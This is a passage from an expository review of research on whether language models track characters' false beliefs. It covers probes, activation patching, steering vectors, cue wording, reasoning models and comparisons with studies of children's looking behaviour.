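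In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe related experiments on Pythia-1B, which an AI system designed and ran. In one example, the model is given a text saying that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. Switching off one attention head lowered accuracy on questions about such beliefs from 86% to 34%, while switching off three other heads raised it to 100%.

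In the second result, removing those three heads seems mostly to have changed which of the two locations the model tends to name, rather than to have revealed correct beliefs that the heads were suppressing. Accuracy on questions about the real location fell from 78% to 21%, so the model was usually naming the believed location whichever question it got.

In both studies the text states the belief outright, whereas Noor's belief has to be inferred from what she saw. Other tests in the router study require inferring beliefs from sight, but these do not. The errors in the router study also came from the researchers' intervention. No published study appears to have applied patching to errors that models make on their own in first-order false-belief stories.

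### Wrong answers to nested questions

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did examine naturally occurring errors, but on questions about beliefs about beliefs. Suppose Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk in front of her manager, and the manager later watches a coworker replace it with almond milk while Noor is away. "What does the manager think Noor believes is in the pitcher?" is a second-order question, and the answer is oat milk. Without Noor, the question becomes "What does the manager think is in the pitcher?", and the answer is almond milk. A model that answers "almond milk" to the second-order question has therefore given the correct answer to the question without Noor.

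Many nested questions in existing tests are easier than they look. If everyone watched the last move together, the answer depends on that one event, no matter how many people the question names. You et al. therefore wrote HopToM, a set of questions in which each level depends on a different event. Four leading models averaged 20% on the fourth-order questions when answering directly, and 20 people who could not reread the stories scored 7%.

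The researchers studied the errors of two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. On fourth-order questions, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen3's matched the right answer to a shallower version of the question. Some matches will be coincidental, because a fourth-order question has three shallower versions and a story mentions a limited number of places.

To find out which paragraphs of the story an answer depended on, they blocked attention from the question and answer to one paragraph at a time. They measured how far the log-probability of the model's original answer fell, in nats (natural-log units). A fall of 12 nats makes the answer about 160,000 times less likely.

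| Paragraph hidden | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers: paragraph that settles the full question | 16.7 nats | 12.1 nats |
| Correct answers: one paragraph that settles a shallower question | 0.5 nats | 0.2 nats |
| Shallower-question errors: paragraph that settles the shallower question | 12.6 nats | 11.2 nats |
| Shallower-question errors: paragraph that settles the full question | 0.01 nats | 0.13 nats |

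The last two rows cover the errors that matched a shallower question, 214 from Gemma and 187 from Qwen3. The paragraph for that shallower question had the largest effect of any paragraph in 81% of Gemma's cases and 90% of Qwen3's. You et al. conclude that the models had selected evidence for the wrong perspective.

If a model wrongly answers "the pantry", hiding the paragraph that puts the cake in the pantry should make that answer less likely, whatever caused the error. The near-zero effect of hiding the other paragraph is more informative. If a correct belief had been competing with the wrong answer, hiding the paragraph that supported that belief should have made the wrong answer more likely.

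However, there may have been little room for an increase. The log-probability of an answer already at 95% can rise by only 0.05 nats, so a weaker competing answer could have gone unnoticed. Measuring the margin between the right and wrong answers would be a better test. The blocking also stops direct attention only from the question and answer, so information that later paragraphs had already picked up would still get through.

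To study how the models combine the people in a nested question, You and colleagues patched activations token by token between pairs of third-order questions that differed in one name. Information about the changed person went straight from the name to the last token, and patching the other people's tokens had little effect. The models thus showed no clear sign of working through the chain one person at a time, although the researchers do not rule out that the models represent the intermediate beliefs somewhere.

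The same models did better when they did not have to follow the chain themselves. In the HopTrace method, the model lists who learned what and who knew about it, and an ordinary program then answers from the list. On questions without shortcuts, accuracy rose from about 10% to 58% for Gemma and to 31% for Qwen3. The models could therefore extract at least some of the necessary information when told to list it. As with steering, this doesn't show that they extracted it when answering directly.

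### Retrieval errors and lost beliefs

A model may answer wrongly because it retrieved the wrong perspective. In Noor's story, the last token would hold "second" when it should hold "first". Every later step would then work correctly. The answer lookback would fetch the second drink, and the model would answer "almond milk" without suppressing a correct belief. In miscalibration and misalignment, by contrast, the model works out the right answer but loses it before or at the output. Moving the cut-off would correct a retrieval error only if the right perspective had also influenced the answer margin.

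A probe could still find Noor's belief on such an item, because some attention heads may compute her belief without affecting the retrieval that produces the answer. The ready-made statements in Zhu and colleagues' probing prompts may also lead the model to use a different route from the one it uses to answer questions.

In the router study, a linear probe on the colour words in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct identified with perfect accuracy whether a colour came from the belief sentence or the reality sentence. But the part of the activations at those words that controlled the answer did not distinguish between the two, so the answer doesn't seem to depend on that information at that point.

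With nested questions, a probe can also give the right answer by reading the wrong belief. In the story about the manager, a probe that reads Noor's own belief gives "oat milk", which is also what the manager thinks she believes. The probe can therefore be right even if the model has no information about the manager's view of her.

These cases all count as tracking without a correct answer under the definition used here, as long as the probe measures the belief in question, but they involve different failures. "The model knew but didn't say" is a fair description only if the belief reached the process that selects the answer. It probably fits Mistral's 13 replies that gave the wrong letter but stated the right belief, because the model had retrieved the belief at least by the time it wrote the sentence.

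The swaps on Llama-3-70B could be adapted to separate the two failures on a single story. When the model wrongly answers "almond milk" for Noor, a researcher could copy the last token's activations from the layers that hold "first" or "second" and insert them into a run on an unrelated story that has two states of its own. If the model then answers with the new story's first state, the original run had selected Noor's belief and lost it later. If it answers with the second, the original run had already selected the wrong milk.

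This test needs a model that uses lookbacks and still gets many first-order stories wrong. Mistral makes many of these errors, but there is no published evidence that it uses lookbacks.

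## Right answers without belief tracking

Mistral answered 95% of BigToM's true-belief questions correctly, but a model that always named the real state of the world would have scored 100%. Each story has two versions, one in which the character sees a change and one in which the character misses it. Mistral answered both versions correctly for 31% of the stories. For another 64%, it named the real state both times, which was right when the character saw the change and wrong when the character missed it. So about two thirds of its correct true-belief answers came from stories where it gave the same answer when the character's belief was false.

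An answer that comes from tracking a belief should change when the belief changes. If it stays the same, something other than the belief was enough to produce it. "Correct answer without tracking" therefore describes how the model reached its answer, and the model may still have had information about the belief, as the probes on Mistral suggest.

In a false-belief story, naming the real state always gives the wrong answer. But a model could still answer correctly without tracking beliefs if it generally prefers the old state, recognizes a familiar story pattern, or responds to a word in the question.

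### Familiar stories with one detail changed

The Sally-Anne test is so well known that it probably appears, with its solution, many times in language models' training data. A model could answer new versions by following the pattern that people look for a moved object in its old place. To test for this, researchers keep the pattern but change a detail so that the usual answer becomes wrong. Tomer Ullman did this with GPT-3 in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). Shapira, Levy and colleagues ran further stress tests in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2024), whose title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's movements. In both papers, models failed after small changes to questions they had answered correctly.

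Ullman's stories may be in newer models' training data, so de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new ones on the same principles for *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. One new story alters a familiar test in which a container has a misleading label and someone who hasn't looked inside believes the label. Jake puts children's toys into a shoe box, closes it and writes the label himself. He then reads the label, "nike shoes". He should still believe that the box contains toys, because he put them there.

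Anthropic's model Claude, with its reasoning mode switched off, answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes, explaining that the label would override his memory. That answer would be correct in the familiar test, but it is wrong here because Jake packed the box and wrote the label himself. When the researchers asked why, Claude pointed out these facts and changed its answer to toys.

de Haan and colleagues take such cases to mean that the model had the necessary ability but did not reliably find the right solution. The correction is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because a follow-up "Why?" can hint that the first answer was wrong. Claude's second reply began by telling the researchers that they were right to question it.

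A failure on an altered story makes it more likely that a shortcut produced the earlier success, since a model that tracked the character's belief should have answered both versions correctly. But a model could track beliefs in plain stories and use the shortcut when a story closely resembles a famous test. The altered story may also be harder for reasons unrelated to beliefs.

### How the question changes the answer

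*Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022) uses stories designed to rule out several simple shortcuts. In one, Sean puts a book in a box, and Anna moves it to a basket. Sean watches her move it and then leaves the room in the true-belief version, but leaves before she moves it in the false-belief version. After he returns, the story ends with one of two unfinished sentences, "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the". The first is an explicit cue because it mentions a belief, and the second is an implicit cue.

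There are 12 stories with 16 versions each. Every version mentions both locations twice, and the versions vary which location comes first and which comes last. A model that always chose the first location, the last location or the real one would score 50%. The researchers compared the probabilities of the two possible endings:

log-odds = log p(old location) − log p(new location)

A positive value counts as choosing the old location, which is right in the false-belief version and wrong in the true-belief version.

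GPT-3 scored 74.5% and people scored 82.7%. The human score excludes 543 of the 1,156 participants, most of them for wrong answers to factual questions about where the object was. Among all participants who named one of the two locations, accuracy was 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's.

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, repeated the test on 41 open-weight models. The models averaged 56.4% accuracy, and the best, versions of OLMo 2 13B, matched GPT-3's 74.5%. In 14 models, the log-odds differed reliably between the true-belief and false-belief versions, always in the right direction. The analysis may have missed weak sensitivity in some of the other 27, because it used only 12 stories and corrected strictly for testing so many models.

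Accuracy well above 50% on these stories means that a model's answers depend on something that differs between the versions. That could be what Sean knows, or just the words that describe it. A model might have learned to associate "watches" with the new location and "while he is away" with the old one, without attributing a belief to anyone.

Both studies also found that "thinks" pushed models towards the old location. Suppose that after "goes to get", a model's log-odds for "box" over "basket" are −2 when Sean watched the move and −0.5 when he missed it. The model answers "basket" both times. If "thinks" adds 2.5 to each, the log-odds become +0.5 and +2, and the model answers "box" both times. False-belief accuracy rises from 0% to 100%, and true-belief accuracy falls from 100% to 0%. The difference between the versions is still 1.5, so "thinks" has acted as a threshold offset without making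 the model any better at telling them apart.

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn found this crossover across 17 models in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026). They fitted a regression that predicts whether an answer is right from the model's size and training, what the character knows, and the cue. The interaction between knowledge and cue was 2.07 in log-odds of a right answer (95% interval 1.70 to 2.46). Switching from "thinks" to "goes to get" therefore multiplied the odds of a right answer by a factor about eight times (e^2.07) as large in true-belief stories as in false-belief ones.

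They also report accuracies for four sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of its main training. Converting these into how often each model named the old location shows the cue's effect.

| OLMo 2 size | "Goes to get", character missed the move | "Goes to get", character saw it | "Thinks", character missed the move | "Thinks", character saw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 23% | 29% | 25% |
| 7B | 4% | 0% | 56% | 31% |
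| 13B | 54% | 10% | 94% | 81% |
| 32B | 83% | 25% | 98% | 65% |

After "thinks", OLMo 2 13B answered 94% of the false-belief stories correctly, but it also named the old location in 81% of the true-belief stories, where that was wrong. In at least 75% of the story pairs, it gave the old location whether or not the character had seen the move. These right answers to false-belief questions are therefore uninformative, as Mistral's right answers to true-belief questions mostly were because Mistral favoured the real state.

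After "goes to get", the same model scored only 54% on false beliefs, but its answers followed the character's knowledge more closely than after "thinks". It named the old location 44 percentage points more often when the character had missed the move than when the character knew about it, versus 13 points after "thinks". For the 32B model, sensitivity (d′) was about 1.65 with either cue, so "thinks" seems to have changed only the model's bias toward one answer (the criterion). These estimates are rough because each cell had only 48 stories.

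### Why "thinks" has this effect

People usually say that someone "knows" something when they themselves accept it as true, and more often say "thinks" when the belief is doubtful or false. A model trained on text could learn that association. In these stories, it would make the model's answers more accurate when the character is mistaken and less accurate when the character is right.

In the study of 41 models, "thinks" also shifted people towards the old location, about as much as it shifted models in the middle of the range. But people responded more strongly than any model tested to what the character had seen. So someone influenced by "thinks" may still be tracking beliefs. The effect becomes a problem when it is strong enough to override the rest of the story.

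Kouwenhoven and colleagues then looked for the effect inside OLMo 2 7B Instruct. They built a "think vector" in the same way as Bortoletto and colleagues' steering vectors, using pairs of stories that differed only in the final sentence (explicit cue minus implicit cue). They tested it on a scenario left out of the calculation. Since the character sees the same things in both stories of a pair, the vector should contain little or no information about what the character saw.

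Adding the vector in layers 10 to 12 raised accuracy on false-belief stories with the implicit cue and lowered it on the matching true-belief stories. Subtracting it had the opposite effects. In stories with the explicit cue, subtracting the vector lowered accuracy on false beliefs and raised it on true ones, which suggests that the model's ordinary answers after "thinks" depend partly on this direction. However, adding the vector to false-belief stories that already contained "thinks" also reduced accuracy, which doesn't fit the pattern.

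The researchers describe the vector as the causal driver of the behaviour, but the two final sentences differ in more than the verb. In one, the book "is in the", and in the other, Sean goes to get it "from the". Getting a book from somewhere suggests finding it there, which would favour the real location. The vector could reflect that suggestion as much as the meaning of "thinks". Kouwenhoven and colleagues propose testing other verbs, such as "believe" and "assume". Using them in the same sentence frame would help separate the two explanations.

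### A character who always knows

The June 2026 paper *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* used the same passages but changed the person in the last sentence. In Sean's story, the question would now be about Anna. She moved the book to the basket herself, so she knows it is there regardless of what Sean saw, and the new location is always the right answer.

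After "thinks", OLMo 2 13B gave the old location a higher probability on average, even though Anna had put the object in its new place. Its log-odds also shifted towards the old location when the other character had missed the move. Neither the cue nor the other character's knowledge should affect an answer about Anna, but their estimated effects were 3.19 and 1.35.

The model's right answers about Sean may not show belief tracking, because a rule such as "someone missed the move, and the question contains 'thinks', so name the old location" gives the right answer for Sean and the wrong one for Anna. The test is a good control because the story stays the same and only the name at the end changes, so the wrong answers can't come from an unfamiliar plot. A better measure would be the difference between the log-odds for Sean and for Anna in the same false-belief story, which should be large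 if the model links the belief to the right person.

The model usually named the right character when asked who moved the object to its new location, but it could not say who first put the object in its place. It favoured the same name for both questions, so its good score on the question about the move could come from a preference for that character. The preference remained when the researchers used the verb "put" in both questions.

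These tests used OLMo 2 13B before instruction tuning, and all the stories come from 12 templates. The tests don't show how common the problem is in other models.

### What written reasoning changes

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. De Haan and colleagues tested four reasoning models, and Claude in its non-reasoning mode, on their altered stories. A right answer with a right explanation scored 1, and a partly right answer scored 0.5. The table shows averages of their published scores.

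| Model | Ten other questions | Object in a transparent container (two questions) | Object on top of something (two questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning on | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude, reasoning off | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

Reasoning removed all of Claude's errors on the ten other questions but none on the last four. In one of those four, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school. While he is away, Lin moves the flower onto a suitcase and goes out. The flower is now in plain view, so Adu should see it when he walks in. According to its reasoning summary, Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and gave the familiar answer that Adu would look on the chest.

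The summary included what Adu had done, his absence during the move, and what he believed when he returned, but it left out what he would see on entering the room. This is a failure to update a belief rather than a lack of information about it. de Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories are hard because people solve them by picturing the scene. The question may also be ambiguous, since Adu could glance at the chest first. The study has no human scores on the same stories.

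DeepSeek-R1 made a different error in another story about the shoe box. A friend tells Jake that the box contains toys, and Jake believes him. R1 then had to judge whether Jake, who loves shoes, is delighted when he reads the label. It wrote that he knows there are toys inside and so shouldn't be delighted, but after going back and forth it answered that he is. It seems to have treated the claim it was judging as part of the story. R1 stated Jake's belief correctly in its written reasoning but still answered wrongly, so this is closer to tracking without a correct answer.

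Written reasoning can also shift a model's preference. De Haan and colleagues reproduce scores from Kim and colleagues' *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025), including scores on a reworded version of ToMi.

| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no reasoning training | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
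| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

With more reasoning effort, o3-mini became almost perfect on false beliefs and much worse on true ones, while its average stayed the same. Taken alone, the large gain on false beliefs could come from a better understanding of beliefs or from a growing tendency to treat every story as a false-belief test. For o1, more effort improved the true-belief score and hardly changed the false-belief score, so more effort does not always make a model worse on true beliefs.

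*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on three benchmarks and found that the reasoning models did not consistently do better. On HiToM, which includes questions about beliefs nested up to four levels deep, o3's accuracy fell from 0.838 at the lowest effort setting to 0.693 at the highest. The reasoning models did better on ToMBench, a broader test of mental states, and worse on ToMATO, which uses conversations.

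They also found signs that models were working backwards from the answer options. When they removed the options from HiToM, accuracy rose from 0.549 to 0.691 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.481 to 0.629 for Qwen3-8B with reasoning. It fell slightly for Qwen3-8B without reasoning. In their example, the model with options searched the list for an answer it could justify, while the model without them followed the events in order.

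However, the researchers limited most outputs to 2,048 tokens, which is roughly 8,000 to 9,000 characters of English. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM peaked in replies of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, so many of these replies may have hit the limit before giving an answer. That would also explain why Qwen3-8B improved when the researchers stopped its reasoning early and forced it to answer, and why removing a long list of options helped. The results are therefore weak evidence that long reasoning itself makes models worse at tracking beliefs.

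Training a model to reason may change its answers even when it writes no reasoning. Kouwenhoven and colleagues scored reasoning-trained models, like the others, by the probabilities the models assigned to the two locations. The reasoning-trained models were more accurate overall than the base models but did worse on false-belief stories with the implicit cue, so their answers depended even more on the wording of the question.

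These models, all released in 2025 or earlier, avoid some errors on altered stories when they write out their reasoning, but still make others. Models also don't always state the real basis for their answers, as de Haan and colleagues note, so reasoning that mentions the character's belief does not prove that the answer depended on that belief.

### Why a failed probe is weak evidence

A probe trained to detect a belief could do no better than guessing for several reasons, even if the model does track the belief. This result therefore doesn't prove that the model has no information about it.

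The researcher may have trained the probe for too few iterations or probed the wrong attention heads, since probes on most of Mistral's heads did no better than chance. The model may also represent the belief in a form that a linear probe can't read.

Small samples also make probe results hard to interpret. Suppose a probe classifies 54 of 100 held-out items correctly. The 95% interval, about 44% to 64%, includes both the 50% expected from guessing and the 62.5% expected if the belief were readable on a quarter of the items and the probe guessed on the rest. The result is therefore compatible both with no readable information and with a useful amount of it.

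A more powerful probe doesn't solve this, because the probe itself may compute the belief from the words of the story. It makes more sense to test whether the model's answer depends on the belief than to test whether the belief is absent in every possible form.

A failed probe would be stronger evidence that a model doesn't track beliefs if the same method, with the same amount of data, had succeeded on a model known to track them in the same stories. Llama-3-70B is a candidate, because the swaps that revealed its lookbacks are evidence that part of its computation follows what each character knows. The oracle label would be a poor control because it is easier to decode. The researcher should also decide in advance how much decodable belief information would matter, and use enough stories to rule that amount out.

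Stronger evidence would come from changing what the character saw and measuring the change in the answer margin. If the margin barely moves over many pairs of stories, the answer doesn't depend on the character's belief, regardless of what a probe finds. This test requires only the model's output scores. If the margin moves, patching can show whether the effect depends on information about that particular character or on something cruder, such as whether anyone in the story was absent.

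The researcher should also identify how the model does reach its answers. If a suspected cue predicts both the right and the wrong answers, and removing its direction from the activations turns the right answers wrong, the cue explains more about how the model answers than a failed probe could. Subtracting the think vector is a step toward this test, but subtracting a fixed vector is not the same as removing the activations' entire component along that direction.

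### How much of the evidence is internal

No published study appears to have shown, from internal evidence alone, that a model answered correctly without tracking beliefs. Such a study would have to find particular stories where the model answers correctly and show that information about the character's belief played no part in those answers.

The think vector comes closest to producing right answers without belief tracking. Adding it corrected some wrong answers to false-belief questions. The added vector was the same whatever the character had seen, so those corrections did not require any additional tracking. But they came from the researchers' intervention, and the experiment did not measure whether the model also had information about the character's belief. The effect of subtracting the vector is better evidence about ordinary answers, though it shows only that the wording contributed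 to them.

The rest of the evidence is behavioural. The paired scores show that many of Mistral's and OLMo 2 13B's right answers would have stayed the same if the character's belief had been different. The questions about Anna show that OLMo 2 13B can attach the wrong belief to a character. These results give considerable evidence about what the answers depend on, but little about what else the activations contain.

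OLMo 2 13B would be a good model for a fuller test because, after "thinks", it names the old location in both versions of most stories. A researcher could measure the log-odds in those pairs and run a probe at the last token. If neither shows a difference between the versions, and the same probe works on a model that does track beliefs, that would be internal evidence that OLMo 2 13B answers correctly without tracking beliefs.

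## Children's looking and answers, and models' answers and actions

In 1994, the psychologists Wendy Clements and Josef Perner reported that many young children looked to the place where a character with a false belief would search, while saying that he would search somewhere else. This is the obvious human precedent for a language model that tracks a character's belief internally but still gives the wrong answer.

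### Looking right and answering wrong

Clements and Perner acted out a story in which a mouse called Sam put his cheese in one box and went to sleep, and another mouse moved it to a second box. Each box stood near a different exit from Sam's home, so the exit a child looked at could show where the child expected Sam to appear. When Sam woke up, the experimenter wondered aloud where he would look for the cheese and noted where the child looked. The experimenter then asked the child which box Sam would go to.

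The children were between about two and a half and four and a half years old. Those younger than 2 years 11 months mostly looked towards the cheese's real location and also gave it as their answer. Of the older children, about 90% looked towards the exit where Sam would wrongly search, but only about 45% gave that exit as their answer.

Because both figures come from the same children hearing the same story, between 45% and 55% of the older children must have looked to the right place but given the wrong answer. If only 80% had really anticipated Sam's mistake and the rest looked at random, at least 35% would have anticipated it but answered wrongly. Belief studies of language models still lack a figure for this kind of overlap.

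*Mistaken Max befriends Duplo girl* counts seven attempts to replicate the finding of correct looking in children just under three, and all seven succeeded.

### Infants and the replication attempts

Onishi and Baillargeon (2005) tested 15-month-olds without asking them a question. The infants watched an actor hide a toy in one of two boxes. The toy then changed places, either in front of her or without her knowledge, and she reached into one of the boxes. Infants looked longer when she reached into the box that did not match her belief, whether that belief was true or false. Since infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect, many psychologists concluded that the infants had expected her to act on her belief.

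Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007) reported similar results for 25-month-olds, whose gaze seemed to anticipate where a mistaken person would reach. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021) did not confirm this, and concluded that the procedure does not reliably make children predict actions, so it cannot assess what 2-year-olds understand about false beliefs.

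*The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* reports another failed replication. On a scale from −1 (looking only at the wrong door) to 1 (looking only at the correct one), 20 children averaged −0.33. This was not significantly different from zero, but the 95% interval, about −0.68 to 0.02, nearly rules out an average preference for the correct door. Thirteen of the children also answered a direct question, six of them correctly. Their answers were unrelated to where they first looked, though a sample this small can rule out only a strong relationship.

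The largest test comes from ManyBabies, a network of infant laboratories that run the same experiment together. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, tested 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months. They studied the distinction between knowledge and ignorance, which is simpler than the one between true and false belief. In their animation, one character chases another, who hides, and the chaser either knows or doesn't know where. Adults' looks differed between the two conditions as predicted, but toddlers tended to expect the chaser at the real hiding place in both, and even more so when the chaser was ignorant.

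This experiment did not test false beliefs, so it can't show that toddlers fail to track them. But it makes the earlier claims about infants harder to defend, because if toddlers' looks don't distinguish knowledge from ignorance, they are unlikely to reveal a more difficult distinction. The researchers leave open whether the toddlers lacked the competence or the task limited their performance.

Looking in the right direction would not show what a child understands, either, because a rule such as "people look for things where they last saw them" gives the right expectation without any idea of belief. In *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals*, infants seemed, from their looking times, to attribute one person's belief to other people. The paper considers that infants may attribute beliefs too widely, but also that they may be following this rule or reacting to visual novelty. OLMo 2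 13B made a similar error when it attributed to Anna, who had moved the book, the belief of a character who had not seen her move it.

Comparing true-belief and false-belief versions of a task helps with children as it does with models. *Do young children track other's beliefs, or merely their perceptual access?* describes an earlier experiment in which 47 children showed their expectations by looking, moving a mat to one of two boxes, and answering. In their looks and mat movements, more children changed correctly between the two versions than changed in the reverse direction, but their spoken answers did not yet show this pattern. However, 24 of the 47 moved the mat to the full box in both versions, which was correct only when the character's belief was true. A child could also pass both versions by following what the character had seen, without representing what the character believed.

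### Task demands or two systems

One explanation of Clements and Perner's result is that the children understood Sam's belief, but the question was too demanding. To answer, a child must remember the story, understand what the experimenter wants to know, and resist naming the place where the cheese really is. Looking at an exit requires less. If so, children's looks and answers draw on the same understanding of Sam's belief, and removing the demand that causes the wrong answers should make children answer correctly as often as they look at the correct exit.

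Apperly and Butterfill (2009) proposed that people have two systems for tracking beliefs. The first develops early and works quickly with little effort. Adults still use it, but it records only simple relations, such as where a person last encountered an object. The second develops later, takes more effort and can handle beliefs of any kind. If looking draws on the first system and answering on the second, children could look in the right place for a year or more before they answer correctly, and making the question easier would not necessarily help.

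The two explanations differ most clearly on beliefs that the efficient system can't represent. Suppose a cup is red on one side and blue on the other, and Sally has seen each side at different times without realising that it is the same cup. A record of which object she met where can't represent her belief that there are two cups. So the two-system account predicts that even adults' quick looks won't reflect her belief, although they can explain her mistake when asked. If the looks expressed the same understanding as the answers, only with fewer obstacles, there would be no reason for them to fail here.

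The evidence on task demands is mixed. *Mistaken Max befriends Duplo girl* found no difference between a standard version of the task, where children answer a question about the end of the story, and one where they act it out, though some psychologists had expected acting to help. This result counts against only one kind of demand. Westra (2016), in *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task*, accepts that the ability to understand false beliefs develops early but argues that the effort of remembering and suppressing answers can't explain why social and linguistic factors also affect when children pass. On this view, much of the difficulty comes from learning to interpret the conversation. For example, a child might take "Where will Sam look?" as a request to help Sam find his cheese.

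Wang and Leslie, in *Is Implicit Theory of Mind the ‘Real Deal’?*, question the assumption that children's looking is free of the bias towards their own beliefs that distorts their answers. They found the same bias in the eye movements of both preschoolers and adults. They attribute it to the understanding of beliefs itself, which starts from the reasonable assumption that other people believe what we believe.

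Such an assumption would have the same effect as a threshold offset. By Bayes' rule:

log-odds of a false belief = log-odds before the evidence + log of the evidence ratio

If nine in ten beliefs are true, the first term is log(1/9), or about −2.2. The story must then raise the odds of a false belief more than ninefold before "false" becomes the better answer. This shift is the same for every story, so it would look like a misplaced cut-off even though nothing has gone wrong between the belief and the answer. Assuming that most beliefs are true leads to many more errors in a test where half of them are false than in everyday life. Some of the offset in language models' answers about beliefs might have a similar origin, since most beliefs in ordinary text are probably true, but nobody seems to have tested this.

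### What corresponds to a look

A probe is more like a classifier trained on brain scans, which can detect information that the person never uses, than like a child's eye movements. Children look toward the correct exit without being trained to, and looking there brings the event they expect into view. Researchers have to train a probe on correct labels, and its output has no effect on the model.

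The model's output probabilities are a better match for children's looking. The model produces them itself, researchers can read them without training anything, and they may contain a distinction that is missing from the final answer. But the comparison still fails in several ways.

A child can look at one exit while naming the other, but a model that always writes its most probable option can't do the equivalent, because its probabilities and its answer come from the same scores. The correct option's score may rise and still be lower than the wrong option's, whereas most of the older children in Clements and Perner's study favoured the correct exit when looking. Mistral's replies that give the wrong letter but state the correct belief are more like the children's behaviour, because they contain two responses that disagree.

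The timing also differs. Children looked before the question, whereas researchers usually read the answer margin after the model has processed the question. A continuation such as "Sean goes to get the book from the", which mentions no belief, is closer to an unprompted look. After this wording, OLMo 2 13B's choices followed the character's knowledge more closely than after "Sean thinks", but they were less accurate about false beliefs. Whether this counterpart to looking does better than the answer therefore depends on whether one compares sensitivity to the character's knowledge or accuracy.

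The percentages also describe different things. Clements and Perner's 90% is a share of children, each responding to the story, while Mistral's 33% is the share of many stories that the model got right. Responses may vary between children because of age or language ability, and between stories for one model because of the wording or the objects involved.

The two developmental explanations also don't carry over easily to models. A model has no separate muscles for looking and speaking, and researchers have not shown that it must suppress a ready response, as a child may have to. It could still use different internal routes for different questions, which would loosely resemble the two-system account. To show that it does, researchers would need interventions that impair one kind of response and spare the other, since a gap between a probe's result and the model's answer isn't enough evidence.

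Gurney, Pynadath and Ustun (2024) point out in *Spontaneous Theory of Mind for Artificial Intelligence* that asking where Sally will look may itself prompt someone to think about her mind. They argue that research on artificial intelligence relies too heavily on such prompted reasoning and neglects whether a system considers other minds without being prompted. One way to test this is to ask about something that depends on a belief without mentioning the belief.

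### Saying what someone knows and predicting what they will do

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, wrote such questions. In one of their two-sentence stories, a can of Pringles contains moldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to answer three questions:

- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mold?
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mold?
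- Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable?

The first question is directly about Mary's mental state. Answering the other two correctly requires taking that state into account, but neither mentions it. The stories also leave out words such as "sees" and "notices", so the model must infer from common sense that Mary can't see through the can.

Language models generated 3,600 stories about ten kinds of situation, including hidden defects in second-hand goods and the contents of locked devices. Gu and colleagues kept the 1,147 that three human annotators judged valid in every respect. They tested 21 models, the newest from 2025, on questions that random guessing would get right 50% of the time.

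| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

All three questions concern the same stories, so GPT-5 must have answered correctly about awareness and wrongly about behaviour in at least 34% of them, and GPT-4o in at least 46%. These mismatches occur within single stories, but they are between two answers rather than between an answer and an internal measurement.

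In another story, a neighbor sees Emily carrying a toolbox that has a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbor would keep a safe distance and alert animal control instead of offering to help. It gave the same answer when told to think step by step. It began its reasoning with the snake's danger and never established that the neighbor couldn't know about the snake. As Mistral did in its false-belief errors, GPT-4o based its answer on the real state of the world.

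The awareness scores are less impressive than they look, because the main character is unaware in every story and a model that always answered "no" would score 100%. A general leaning towards negative answers would raise the awareness score but lower the judgement score, because the right judgement is always that the action was reasonable. This leaning would not explain the errors about behaviour, where both options are actions. Testing models on stories in which Mary opens the can before going to the cashier would show how much of each score depends on what she knows.

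Gu and colleagues then tried to close the gap in three strong models. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state helped little. Including the awareness question and the model's own answer to it in the prompt helped much more, raising accuracy on behaviour from 49.5% to 82.8% for GPT-4o and from 67.0% to 96.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Accuracy on judgements rose from 24.9% to 84.1% for Claude but reached only 25.8% for Llama-3.1-405B.

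These models could therefore often use the information when they were given it. As with steering, that doesn't show that they had already worked it out when they answered wrongly. As Gu and colleagues point out, the reminder also signals that her awareness matters.

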